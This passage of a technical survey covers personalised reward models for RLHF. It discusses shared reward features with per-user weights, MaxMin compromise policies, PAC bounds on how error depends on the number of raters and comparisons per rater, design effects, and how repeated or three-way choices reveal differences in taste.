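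Real tastes can be much milder than those in the divided population. In Community Alignment, for example, users split over paragraphs and bulleted lists. Suppose two responses differ only in format, and by a typical amount. With the estimates of Movva and colleagues, the formula implies that always choosing the list would succeed about 59% of the time, and that knowing each user's exact preference would raise this to about 61%. The gain can be larger when responses differ in several ways at once.

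The formula also gives an upper limit on success, because it assumes that the system knows $z$ exactly, while a real system has to estimate it from past choices. In the divided population, if each person's leaning carries over from one prompt to the next, copying a user's single past choice succeeds 82% of the time, and following the majority of three past choices succeeds about 88% of the time. A few choices capture most of the gain there because the model has only one strong preference to learn. People with many weaker preferences would need to supply more comparisons. Like Borda count, the game does not account for how much a person cares.

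### How much of the model should belong to one person?

The definition of $r_h$ does not specify how much the rewards of different people may have in common. This choice matters because each person supplies so little data.

The table compares five families of model. For the counts, suppose there are 1,000 raters and a language model turns each prompt and response into 1,024 numbers, which stay fixed. The final representation in the baseline model of Barreto and colleagues is this size. Suppose also that every reward, group reward and reward feature is a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers.

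| Family | Specific to each user | Fitted for 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | nothing | 1,024 numbers |
| A separate model per rater | 1,024 numbers | 1,024,000 numbers |
| Five groups | a group label | 5,120 numbers and 1,000 labels |
| 32 shared features with user weights | 32 numbers | 64,768 numbers |
| A network that reads past choices | nothing fitted; the network computes a vector | the network's own parameters |

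A separate model for each rater can represent any taste, but the median PRISM rater's 50 or so comparisons are too few to determine its 1,024 numbers. Many different settings of those numbers would fit the rater's choices perfectly but predict the next one differently. Refitting the whole language model for each person is even worse, and Barreto and colleagues call it infeasible to train all 2 billion parameters of their baseline for each of 500 users.

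Grouping raters reduces the number of reward models to learn. A developer could define the groups in advance by age or nationality, but Bose and colleagues point out that this can overlook differences within each group. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, instead find the groups from raters' choices. In their analysis, using more groups makes each group's reward fit its members better but leaves fewer comparisons to learn it from.

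Most of the recent work discussed here uses shared features with user weights. The model computes d reward features for each response, which are learned numerical properties that are the same for everyone, and each user has a weight for each feature:

$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{hk}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

If one feature measures length and another formality, a user with weights of −1 and 0.5 dislikes long answers and mildly likes formal ones. In practice, the features may not be so easy to name. Bose and colleagues trace the idea to collaborative ranking, a method for recommending items such as films. It uses a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, where most cells are empty. If every row is a mixture of the same few basic rows, one user's choices can help predict another's missing entries. For language models, the table would be impossibly large because each pairing of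 a prompt with a possible response is a separate item, so a neural network computes the features of whatever response it receives.

The saving comes from learning the features only once. In the table, the features take 32 × 1,024 numbers, and each rater's weights add 32 more. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) stresses that once the features are fixed, a new rater needs only a new set of weights, which can be learned from a few comparisons.

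Barreto and colleagues let a user's weights be any numbers, while Bose and colleagues require them to be non-negative and add up to one. *PAL* (2024) similarly describes each user as a blend of a few prototypes. A blend stays within the range of the prototypes, so it may poorly fit someone with unusual tastes. Non-negative weights also can't turn a feature that rewards length into a penalty, so the model needs a separate feature that rewards short answers to represent a user who dislikes long ones.

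The other families are closely related to this one. If everyone has the same weights, the result is a shared model, and if only five sets of weights exist, it is a model with five groups. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features and shared parameters, the model can effectively become a separate model for each rater. Kang proves that the fastest learning rates in his setting require users' weights to cover, between them, every direction of taste that could change which response is best.

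A network can infer a user's preferences from their past choices without being fitted to that user. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), an encoder network turns a user's past comparisons into a vector, which the reward model takes as an extra input. A language model with the user's earlier choices in its prompt works on the same principle. Adding a user is easy, but the network must already have learned to infer preferences from a handful of choices.

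### Serving each user, or finding one compromise

Developers may want to model individual rewards without giving each person different answers. They may have no way of knowing who is asking, or they may want one set of rules for everybody, for example about which requests to refuse. Barreto and colleagues separate methods that specialise a system to each user from methods that seek a single policy as a compromise. (A policy, in reinforcement learning, is a way of choosing actions, which here means the language model that writes the responses.)

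Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take the compromise route. Their method starts with a chosen number of groups and a reward model for each. It assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices, refits each reward model to its group, and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains one policy $\pi$ to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off:

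$$\max_{\pi}\,\Big[\min_{u}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

Here $u$ indexes the groups, and the KL term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with strength $\beta$. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to favour that group.

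Their experiments with simulated raters show why a minority might want this. When two groups with different preferences supplied equal amounts of data, a shared reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The grouping procedure sorted every rater correctly within four rounds, but the task was easy because the simulated raters formed two distinct groups and the researchers had set the procedure to produce two.

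They also compared the resulting policies with the starting model, using GPT-4 as the judge. On one dataset, the MaxMin policy won 60% of comparisons by the minority's standard, against 45% for a policy trained on the ten-to-one shared reward. By the majority's standard, the two policies won 57.5% and 55%. The test had only 50 prompts, so each figure could be off by about 14 points. The evidence that the minority gained is therefore suggestive at best.

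How well one policy can serve both groups depends on whether their preferences conflict. In a smaller experiment on film reviews, 80% of the preference data favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Neither group cared much about what the other wanted, so a short, positive review could please both, and the MaxMin policy learned to write such reviews. In the divided population, no response pleases both groups, so one policy does best for its worse-off group by picking each response half the time, which gives both groups a success rate of 0.5. A policy conditioned on the user gives both groups a success rate of 0.9.

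The worst-off rule also compares rewards between groups, but there is no basis for that comparison in choices alone. Scores have no fixed zero point, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores may stop that group from counting as the worst off. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore need a convention for putting the groups' rewards on a common scale, and the result may depend on that convention.

A single policy for all users can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Borda count can, and Park and colleagues design payments to discourage this. User-specific weights give users less reason to misreport, because those who do mostly get worse answers.

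## How does the error depend on the number of raters and on comparisons per rater?

A reward model's average loss on comparisons by anyone in the population matters more than its average loss on the training comparisons, which a developer can easily compute. Barreto and colleagues limit the gap between these two losses with a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, which guarantees that, with a stated probability, the gap is at most a stated amount. The number of raters, $m$, and the number of comparisons per rater, $n$, enter the bound separately, and extra raters reduce it more than extra comparisons per rater do.

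### The bound for one fixed model

Proposition 1 in Barreto and colleagues' paper applies to a single model chosen before seeing the data. The log-loss has no upper limit, so they cap it and divide by the cap, which puts every loss between 0 and 1. With a cap of 5, for example, a model that always predicts 50–50 has a loss of 0.69/5, or about 0.14, which is a useful baseline for the bounds below.

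Comparisons by the same rater depend on each other, but the raters are independent. The proof therefore starts by averaging the loss over each rater's $n$ comparisons, which leaves $m$ independent numbers between 0 and 1. The mean of these numbers is the training loss, $L_S$, and the expected value of each one is the population loss, $L_D$.

Bernstein's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often the mean of independent numbers strays far from its expected value. If $V$ is the variance of the rater averages, then for any gap $\varepsilon$

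$$P\big(|L_S - L_D| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{2V + \tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon}\right).$$

A rater's average can differ from the population loss for two reasons. The rater may have had an unusually easy or hard set of comparisons, or the model may suit this person unusually well or badly. By the law of total variance, the two contributions add up:

$$V = \frac{V_w}{n} + V_b.$$

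Here $V_w$ is the within-rater variance, which measures how much the loss varies between comparisons by the same rater, averaged over raters. The between-rater variance, $V_b$, measures how much the model's average loss varies between raters. Variation between comparisons averages out as a rater does more of them, so $V_w$ is divided by $n$. $V_b$ is not, because a rater whose preferences the model predicts poorly will still have a high average loss after a thousand comparisons.

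Now let $\delta$ be an acceptable chance of failure, such as 5%, and write $g = \ln(2/\delta)$. Setting the right-hand side of Bernstein's inequality equal to $\delta$ gives a quadratic equation in $\varepsilon$,

$$m\varepsilon^2 - \tfrac{2}{3}g\varepsilon - 2gV = 0,$$

and its positive root is the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|L_D - L_S| \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{V_w}{n} + V_b\right)}\right].$$

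With many raters, the bound is close to $\sqrt{2gV/m}$, so halving the error takes about four times as many raters. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters shrinks only the $V_w/n$ term, so the bound levels off above zero. Adding raters brings it to zero, even if each makes only one comparison.

The same two sources of error appear in federated learning, where many phones or hospitals train one model without pooling their data. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) distinguishes the performance gap between training data and unseen data from the gap between participating devices and devices that never took part. If raters take the place of devices, the first gap depends on $V_w/n$ and the second on $V_b$.

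### How to spend 1,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 comparisons and wants a guarantee that holds with 95% confidence. For illustration, suppose also that the variance is 0.04 within raters and 0.01 between raters. The last column gives the ordinary margin of error, $1.96\sqrt{V/m}$, which assumes that the average follows a bell curve.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Variance of a rater's average | Bound | Ordinary 95% margin |
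|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.014 | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0104 | 0.27 | 0.063 |

Further down the table, each rater's average becomes more reliable, but there are fewer averages, and the second effect is larger. The variance of the training loss is $V/m$, which equals $V_w/(mn) + V_b/m$. Since the total number of comparisons, $mn$, is fixed at 1,000, dividing them differently among raters changes only $V_b/m$, which is smallest when every comparison comes from a different rater. Barreto and colleagues therefore recommend collecting one comparison from each of as many raters as possible. This advice is meant to make the training loss a good estimate of the population loss, but learning which features people's tastes have in common requires several comparisons from the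 same person.

With 100 raters making ten comparisons each, the bound is 0.047. Doubling the comparisons per rater lowers it to 0.044, while doubling the raters lowers it to 0.030. Even with unlimited comparisons from each of the 100 raters, the bound stays near 0.042.

The bound overstates the error when there are very few raters. With ten raters it would be 0.25 even if both variances were zero, because Bernstein's inequality allows for rare, extreme raters whom a sample of ten would probably miss. The ordinary margin of 0.063 is too small, because ten averages are too few for the bell curve to be reliable. Statisticians commonly use the wider *t*-distribution for such small samples, which gives about 0.073. Either way, the margin of error for ten raters with 100 comparisons each is at least four times as large as for 1,000 raters with one each.

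The advice also depends on $V_b$ being greater than zero. If the model had the same average loss for everyone, the way the developer divided the comparisons would affect only the small part of the bound that depends on $m$ alone.

### What another comparison from the same rater is worth

Survey statisticians worked out this arithmetic long before anyone trained a reward model. Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund (2026), in *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning*, trace it to Leslie Kish, who introduced the design effect in 1965. The design effect is the factor by which a sampling scheme raises the variance of an estimate, compared with drawing the same number of independent observations. Medical researchers use it for trials that assign whole groups, such as all the patients of one clinic, to a treatment. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge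 (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula for groups of $n$:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (n-1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{V_b}{V_b + V_w}.$$

The intracluster correlation, $\rho$, is the share of total variance that lies between groups. In preference data, raters correspond to groups and comparisons to patients. With the variances above, $\rho$ is 0.2, so ten comparisons per rater give a design effect of $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$. The 1,000 comparisons from 100 raters are then equivalent to about 357 independent ones. Even unlimited comparisons from the same 100 raters would be equivalent to only 500, because each rater can contribute at most the equivalent of $1/\rho$, or five, independent comparisons.

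This is the same variance that appears in Proposition 1, since

$$\frac{V_w}{n} + V_b = \frac{V_w + V_b}{n}\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big].$$

Filatrella and colleagues write that these classical measures of variance don't fit the methods of modern learning theory. This claim seems too strong, because Proposition 1 is a modern learning bound that includes the design effect.

The two populations that choose A over B by 69 to 31 show the extremes of $\rho$. A shared reward model gives A a probability of 0.69, so its loss is 0.37 on each choice of A and 1.17 on each choice of B. If everyone picks A 69% of the time, every rater has the same average loss, $\rho$ is 0, and each comparison counts as an independent one. If 69 raters always want A and 31 always want B, each rater's loss never varies, $\rho$ is 1, and a second comparison of this pair from the same rater adds no information. A developer who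 discarded the record of which rater made each comparison would not know whether 1,000 comparisons from 100 raters were as informative as 1,000 independent comparisons or only 100.

Real datasets differ greatly in this respect. The table shows what each dataset would be worth for two values of $\rho$ if all its raters had given the same number of comparisons.

| | Raters | Comparisons per rater | Worth if $\rho$ = 0.2 | Worth if $\rho$ = 0.02 |
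|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | about 1,470 | 570 | 5,600 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | about 50 | 6,900 | 38,000 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | about 200 | 18,000 | 140,000 |

PRISM has fewer than half as many comparisons as HH-RLHF, but at $\rho = 0.2$ it gives about twelve times as much information about the population's average loss. The estimate of information from HH-RLHF is probably too high, because 28 of its raters supplied most of the data and the simple formula understates how much information is lost when raters contribute unequally.

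The value of $\rho$ depends on the model as well as the raters. A developer can estimate it from a pilot in which each rater makes at least two comparisons, since one comparison per rater is not enough to separate $V_w$ from $V_b$. The variance of the losses within each rater, averaged over raters, estimates $V_w$. The variance of the raters' averages estimates $V_w/n + V_b$, so subtracting $V_w/n$ leaves an estimate of $V_b$. Rutterford and colleagues warn that estimates of $\rho$ are often very uncertain, so the calculation is worth repeating with a higher value.

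Comparisons from the same round of judging also overlap, since they share a prompt. Rutterford and colleagues give a formula for such nested data, using the example of pupils within classrooms within schools. Suppose the total variance is 0.05, with 0.01 between raters, 0.02 between rounds by the same rater, and 0.02 between comparisons in the same round. A rater who completes ten rounds of three comparisons would then provide as much information as 3.9 independent comparisons, against 4.4 if all 30 had separate prompts. Grouping comparisons into rounds makes little difference here because most of the error comes from differences between raters. Filatrella and colleagues extend their bound to any number of such layers and similarly find that the top layers matter most, because each draw there affects a large part of the data.

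### When recruiting a rater costs money

One comparison per rater is the best use of a fixed number of comparisons, but recruiting each new rater usually adds a cost. The developer may have to advertise, verify the person's identity and explain the task before the first comparison.

Let $c_r$ be the cost of recruiting a rater and $c_c$ the cost of a comparison. A budget $T$ then pays for $m = T/(c_r + nc_c)$ raters, and the variance of the training loss is

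$$\frac{V}{m} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{V_w}{n} + V_b\right)(c_r + nc_c).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on $n$. One is $V_w c_r/n$, which falls as each recruited rater does more work. The other is $V_b c_c n$, which rises because the budget pays for more comparisons by people the developer has already sampled. The total is smallest when the two are equal:

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{c_r V_w}{c_c V_b}}.$$

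Rutterford and colleagues give the same formula for clinical trials. If recruiting a rater costs as much as 20 comparisons, the variances above give $n = \sqrt{20 \times 4}$, or about nine comparisons per rater. Because of the square root, overestimating the recruiting cost fourfold only doubles the number of comparisons per rater.

The variance also rises only a little when the number of comparisons per rater is somewhat off the optimum. With these numbers, it is 7% above the minimum with five comparisons per rater and 15% above with 20. It is 2.5 times the minimum with one comparison per rater and three times the minimum with 100. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* works through a medical example with similar results, in which each subject costs 60 and each measurement 10. The formula gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per subject,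 and the study costs 12,180 with one measurement per subject, 8,400 with four and 9,660 with eight.

The full bound in Proposition 1 is smallest with slightly more raters than the simple formula gives, because part of the bound depends on $m$ alone. On a budget worth 3,000 comparisons, the minimum is 0.045, at about five or six comparisons per rater. The formula's choice of nine gives 0.046, so the formula is good enough.

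### From a fixed model to a fitted one

Proposition 1 applies when a developer tests a finished model on new raters. It doesn't apply to the training loss of a fitted model, because training selects the model that does best on the training data, and some of that success will be due to chance.

Proposition 2 deals with this by guaranteeing the estimate for every model in a class at once. A class is the set of all models that training could have produced, such as every setting of a network's parameters. It usually contains infinitely many models, but many are nearly the same. The covering number $N_\alpha$ is the smallest number of representative models needed so that every model in the class has a representative whose loss is within $\alpha$ of its own for every user, prompt, pair of responses and choice. If the training losses of all the representatives are accurate, then so are those of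 the other models, with at most $2\alpha$ of additional error.

The chance that at least one representative has a misleading training loss is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the proof divides the allowed failure rate among them. This replaces $g = \ln(2/\delta)$ with $g_\alpha = \ln(2N_\alpha/\delta)$. Write $\hat c$ for the fitted model, $c^*$ for the best model in the class, and $B(g, V)$ for the right-hand side of Proposition 1, which depends on $g$ and on the variance $V$ of a rater's average. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

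$$L_D(\hat c) \le L_D(c^*) + 2\inf_\alpha\big[B(g_\alpha, V_{\max}) + 2\alpha\big],$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest value of $V_w/n + V_b$ for any model in the class. A small $\alpha$ makes the approximation better but requires more representatives, and the infimum picks the best trade-off. The factor of 2 is there because the fitted model may look better than it is while the best model looks worse.

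The bracket depends on the covering number only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as the class gets larger. With 1,000 raters, one comparison each and a variance of 0.05, going from one model to a million representatives raises the part of the bracket before $2\alpha$ from 0.020 to 0.048.

### When a user-specific class helps

A user-specific class contains every shared model, since a model's output need not depend on the user. Its best model is therefore at least as good as the best shared one, but its covering number is at least as large. Moving from the shared class to the user-specific one lowers the total bound only if the best achievable loss, $L_D(c^*)$, drops by more than the estimation term rises.

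If everyone has the same preferences, a user-specific model can't improve on the best shared model and generally needs more data. If preferences differ, it can do substantially better. In the divided population, where people choose $y$ with probability 0.9 or 0.1, the best shared model has a log-loss of 0.69, while a model that knows each user's preference has a log-loss of 0.33. In the indifferent population, both have a log-loss of 0.69.

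Barreto and colleagues also argue that a model that knows the user may treat people more evenly, so the user-specific class could have a lower between-rater variance. With many comparisons per rater, this could reduce the effect of variance on the bound. Their proof does not support this argument. The bound must hold for every model in a class at once, so it depends on the largest variance of a rater's average among them, and adding models can't lower that maximum. Their main text instead uses the variances of the model whose loss varies most across single comparisons. That model can have a low between-rater variance, but when $n$ is more than one, another model in the class may have more variable rater averages, and the bound must cover it too. The benefit of a user-specific class in Proposition 2 comes entirely from $L_D(c^*)$.

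Between-rater variance is also a poor measure of how much people disagree. In the divided population, the best shared model gives $y$ a probability of 0.508. Its average loss is 0.68 for people who usually choose $y$ and 0.71 for people who usually choose $y'$, so the between-rater variance is tiny even though the groups want opposite things. The training loss would estimate the population loss very accurately, but both would be barely better than the loss from guessing. A small bound on the difference between the two losses therefore doesn't mean that the model performs well.

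A more basic difficulty is that when each user has their own weights, the class includes weights for everyone in the population, and raters' comparisons cannot determine the weights of someone who has never rated anything. With a million users and 32 reward features, the covering number has to allow for 32 million weights. Barreto and colleagues avoid this by treating adaptation as part of the model, which computes each user's weights from $\hat n$ of that user's comparisons, so only the shared parameters remain to be covered. The guarantee then applies if training also computes weights this way. The reward-feature models in their experiments instead learn the raters' weights directly, so it does not quite apply to them.

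The problem is smaller when the model only has to serve raters already in the data. Park and colleagues bound the average squared error in these raters' predicted choice probabilities by a constant times $\ln(N/\delta)/(mn)$, where $N$ is a covering number for their class of rewards and $mn$ is the total number of comparisons. Because the bound is divided by the total number of comparisons, it has no floor from unseen people. But each new rater adds weights to learn, which increases $N$, so recruiting more raters cannot by itself bring the bound to zero.

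### Why the general guarantee is empty for language

Proposition 3 gives a limit on the covering number that holds for any class of models. If there are $|\mathcal H|$ users, $|\mathcal X|$ possible prompts and $|\mathcal Y|$ possible responses, then

$$N_\alpha \le (1/\alpha)^{|\mathcal H||\mathcal X||\mathcal Y|^2}.$$

The proof treats each combination of a user, a prompt and two responses as a separate problem. It rounds the model's prediction for each combination to one of at most $1/\alpha$ values, then counts all the ways of assigning these values to the combinations. This count does not account for the possibility that someone who likes short answers about necklaces will also like short answers about hot pots.

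This would require a lot of data even in a toy example. With 1,000 users, 100 prompts and two possible responses, the exponent is 400,000. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the logarithm of the covering number could be as high as 1.8 million. The developer would need more than 12 million raters, drawn with repeats from those 1,000 users, to bring the part of the bracket before $2\alpha$ down to 0.1. Real language has far more possible prompts. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows $10^{60}$ prompts of 20 words. The bound then exceeds 1 for any conceivable dataset, which makes it uninformative because no loss exceeds 1.

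Models with shared structure have much smaller covering numbers. As a rough guide, suppose that covering a model with $p$ parameters takes $(1/\alpha)^p$ representatives. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a variance of 0.05, the same part of the bracket falls to 0.1 when there are about 77 raters for each parameter:

| Shared parameters | Raters needed |
|---|---|
| 1,024 (one reward on a frozen language model) | 79,000 |
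| 32,768 (32 reward features on a frozen language model) | 2.5 million |
| 2 billion (the whole of Barreto and colleagues' baseline) | 150 billion |

Even with that many raters, the bound guarantees only that the fitted model's loss is within 0.24 of the best model's, and predicting 50–50 with a cap of 5 gives a loss of just 0.14. These numbers are unsuitable for planning data collection. Large neural networks routinely generalise well with far more parameters than training examples, and Filatrella and colleagues point out that classical measures of complexity can't explain why.

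Their own approach depends on the training procedure rather than the size of the model class. They imagine drawing two candidates for each place among the raters, using one and setting the other aside. If the trained model would be nearly the same whichever candidate took part, its training loss should be close to its population loss on average. Differential privacy limits how much any one contribution can alter the result, so it bounds the expected gap between the two losses. With a strict privacy setting of 0.01 at each of the two layers, raters and comparisons, the bound is about 0.04 regardless of how many models are in the class. However, training this private may add so much noise that the model learns little, and the bound would still hold.

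### A guarantee for logistic models

Proposition 4 takes a different way around the covering number. It considers only logistic regression on a vector that joins together numerical descriptions of the user, the prompt and the two responses. The vector has length at most 1, and the model's weights have length at most $R$. Barreto and colleagues then use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. For these models, the resulting bound depends on $R$ and the number of raters but not on how many users, prompts or responses exist:

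$$L_D(\hat c) \le L_D(c^*) + \frac{2R}{\sqrt m} + 3\sqrt{\frac{g}{2m}} + B(g, V^*).$$

Here $g$ is $\ln(6/\delta)$, $B$ is the bound from Proposition 1, and $V^*$ is the variance of a rater's average for the best model alone. A user-specific class can therefore reduce the variance part of this bound, as Barreto and colleagues hoped for Proposition 2, if its best model performs more evenly across raters.

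If $R = 1$ and each of 1,000 raters makes one comparison, the three terms after $L_D(c^*)$ add up to 0.23, using the variances from the budget. That is too large to be much use, but with 100,000 raters the total falls to 0.023. A model with $R = 1$ can't give any choice a probability above 73%, so it can't represent strong preferences. Raising $R$ to 5 allows probabilities up to 99%, but increases the total with 100,000 raters to 0.049.

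The number of comparisons per rater hardly affects the error bound. With 1,000 raters and $R = 1$, going from one comparison each to an unlimited number lowers the bound from 0.23 to 0.22. Extra comparisons may still help when fitting a model, because the proof bounds the complexity of a rater's average loss by the complexity of a single comparison. This step leaves out any benefit from additional comparisons.

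The proposition also doesn't cover the kind of model that personalisation needs. A logistic model on a joined vector adds up separate contributions from the user, the prompt and each response, so changing the user shifts the log-odds of choosing the first response by the same amount for every prompt and every pair. Suppose one user likes short answers and another likes long ones. Switching from the first user to the second should lower the log-odds when the first response is the short one and raise them when it is the long one, but the model can only shift them in one direction. If swapping the responses must also flip the sign of the log-odds, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model, the user's contribution has to be zero.

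A reward-feature model avoids this because each user weight multiplies a feature of the response. The proof would also work for a logistic model that used such products as inputs, if the features and the user descriptions were fixed in advance. Proposition 4 doesn't cover learning them from comparisons, which is the difficult part.

Simulations suggest that shared structure can reduce the data requirement far more than these bounds indicate. Kang simulated groups of 10, 50 and 100 users, each with 100 contexts and 100 possible actions, whose rewards all came from one small shared model. With 100 users there are 100 million combinations of user, context and ordered pair of actions, each of which would be a separate problem under Proposition 3. Yet for all three group sizes, the average reward lost by choosing the fitted model's top-ranked action fell exponentially with the number of comparisons.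 This is partly because picking the best action requires only the right order, so the choice can be perfect even when the model's predicted probabilities are somewhat wrong. The test was favourable, since the fitted model had the same form as the one that generated the rewards and the users were all in the training data.

### If the raters are not like the users

Propositions 1, 2 and 4 assume that the raters are a random sample of the people the system will serve. The derivation of Proposition 1 uses this assumption at the start, when it sets each rater's expected loss equal to the population loss. If the assumption is false, adding raters makes the training loss a more precise estimate of something other than the population loss.

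Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.5 for older people and 0.2 for everyone else. If older people make up 30% of users but only 10% of raters, the population loss is 0.29 and the expected training loss is 0.23. Recruiting more raters in the same way would not reduce this gap of 0.06. The gap is three times the bound of 0.020 for 1,000 raters in the budget, so with these numbers a smaller random sample would be better than a large skewed one.

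If the developer knows each rater's age group and each group's share of the users, giving older raters three times their normal weight and everyone else slightly less would correct the average. But the estimate would then depend more heavily on a few people. With one comparison per rater and equal variances in both groups, it would be about as precise as an unweighted estimate from a sample 69% as large. Weighting by age would not correct for differences within an age group, such as older people who sign up for paid online studies being more comfortable with technology than those who don't.

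The assumption can also be too pessimistic. A company building an assistant for its own 200 employees could ask all of them to rate responses. The between-rater variance would then add no sampling error, because there would be no unseen users. Proposition 1 would still count that variance as a source of error, since it treats the 200 employees as random draws from a larger population.

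## How many comparisons must each rater give?

Proposition 1 favours collecting one comparison from each of as many raters as possible, but a single choice reveals almost nothing about the rater's taste. Someone who picks a 53-word answer over a 356-word one may like short answers, may have spotted a mistake in the long one, or may have chosen at random.

The two points are compatible because Proposition 1 is about estimating the loss of a given model. A shared model needs only a prompt and two responses to make a prediction, so one comparison is enough to compute one loss. A user-specific model also needs the user's weights. If adaptation is part of the model, as in the bound of Barreto and colleagues, the developer must first compute those weights from $\hat n$ other choices by the same person, so each rater must make at least $\hat n + 1$ comparisons.

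The extra comparisons affect the budget just as a recruiting cost does. If $n$ counts only the comparisons that the developer scores, the best number is

$$n = \sqrt{\hat n\,V_w/V_b}.$$

With ten comparisons for adaptation and the variances used earlier, this gives about six scored comparisons, for a total of 16 per rater. The estimate then has about half the variance it would have if the developer spent the same budget on raters with one scored comparison each. Holding out each of the 16 in turn and computing the weights from the other 15 would save more, since all 16 would be scored.

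### Asking the same person twice

Training needs several choices per person because single choices, however many people give them, cannot distinguish the divided population described earlier from the indifferent one. If each person answers once, people choose $y$ 50.8% of the time in both populations. If each person answers twice, the two answers match 82% of the time in the divided population and 50% in the indifferent one. A developer who asked 20 people twice, and called the population divided if at least 14 pairs of answers matched, would be right about 94% of the time.

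Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for any population. They code an answer $Y$ as $+1$ or $-1$ and define persistent disagreement, $\tau$, as the variance across people of each person's average answer. If a person's two answers are independent of each other once we know who the person is, then

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[Y^{(1)}Y^{(2)}\big] - \big(\mathbb{E}[Y]\big)^2.$$

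The product of a person's two answers averages to the square of that person's mean answer, so the right-hand side is the variance of mean answers across people. This variance is 0.64 in the divided population and zero in the indifferent one.

Single anonymous answers, by contrast, put almost no limit on $\tau$. When 50.8% of people choose $y$, the theorem allows any $\tau$ from 0 to 0.9997.

Forced choices can also hide ties. If all raters think two responses are equally good but have to pick one, their answers split evenly, and a rater who sees the same pair twice gives the same answer half the time. The same pattern appears when all raters are inconsistent. Adding a "no preference" button distinguishes these cases. Saravanan and colleagues show that the button and the repeated questions provide different information, and that measuring ties and persistent disagreement together requires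 both.

Their guarantee of estimating $\tau$ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 3,500 people who answer a question twice and another 14,000 who answer it once. An ordinary margin-of-error calculation suggests that about 400 people asked twice would be enough. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data built from their own proofs, in which the two answers are independent. A real person who remembers the first answer may repeat it for consistency, which would make tastes look more stable than they are.

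Asking a rater the same question again shows only that a preference persists on that question. A developer could instead ask each rater two different questions and check whether one answer helps predict the other. This is more relevant to personalisation, because users will write new prompts. But if the answers are unrelated, the developer won't know whether the raters chose at random or had firm preferences that didn't carry over to the other question.

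### Choosing among three responses

Another way to learn how tastes vary is to ask raters for richer judgements. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) study raters whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. They ask whether anonymous choices are enough to recover the distribution of weights in the population.

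One binary choice per rater isn't enough to learn how raters' weights differ. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the opposite weights. If the first half chooses a response with probability $\sigma(t)$, the second half chooses it with probability $\sigma(-t)$, and these average to one half. Every comparison therefore splits evenly, whatever the weights are, just as it would if nobody cared about any of the features.

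The paper also claims that no finite number of binary choices per rater is enough, but its proof covers only one choice. In its own example, a second choice from each rater is enough to distinguish a group with preferences from an indifferent group. If the score gap is 2, raters repeat their first choice 79% of the time, compared with 50% for indifferent raters.

The distribution becomes identifiable when each rater picks the best of three responses, if the responses vary enough and some mild conditions hold. Chidambaram and colleagues take this result from econometrics. For example, suppose two populations choose among a long, a medium and a short answer, with length values of 1, 0 and −1. In one population, half the people give length a weight of 2 and half give it a weight of −2. In the other, everyone gives it a weight of 0.

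| | Half like length, half dislike it | Nobody cares about length |
|---|---|---|
| Long preferred to medium | 50% | 50% |
| Long preferred to short | 50% | 50% |
| Long picked from all three | 44% | 33% |
| Medium picked from all three | 12% | 33% |
| Short picked from all three | 44% | 33% |

The medium answer does as well as the others in pairs, but is rarely anyone's favourite when all three are available.

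In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) find the same divide in a different model. They treat the values a random person places on a set of items as draws from a joint normal distribution, whose correlations describe which tastes go together. For three or more items, infinitely many such distributions produce the same pairwise results. For example, when the average values are equal, every pair splits evenly regardless of the correlations. Best-of-three choices determine the average values and correlations, apart from a common shift and scale that no choice could reveal.

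Developers can lose this advantage when they process the data. Many split a choice among several responses into separate pairs, each with the winner and one loser. In the first population above, the medium answer would then lose 79% of its comparisons, although it would win half if people judged it against one other response at a time. A model fitted to these pairs would wrongly learn that people dislike medium answers. Fitting the probability of the whole choice avoids this problem.

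Three-way choices also reveal only how common each taste is, not which taste a particular user has, so serving that user requires some of their own choices. How common each taste is can still matter to a developer who wants one policy for everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that the best target for such a policy is the average reward across user types, and that learning this average requires additional information about the raters.

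### Each rater as a small learning task

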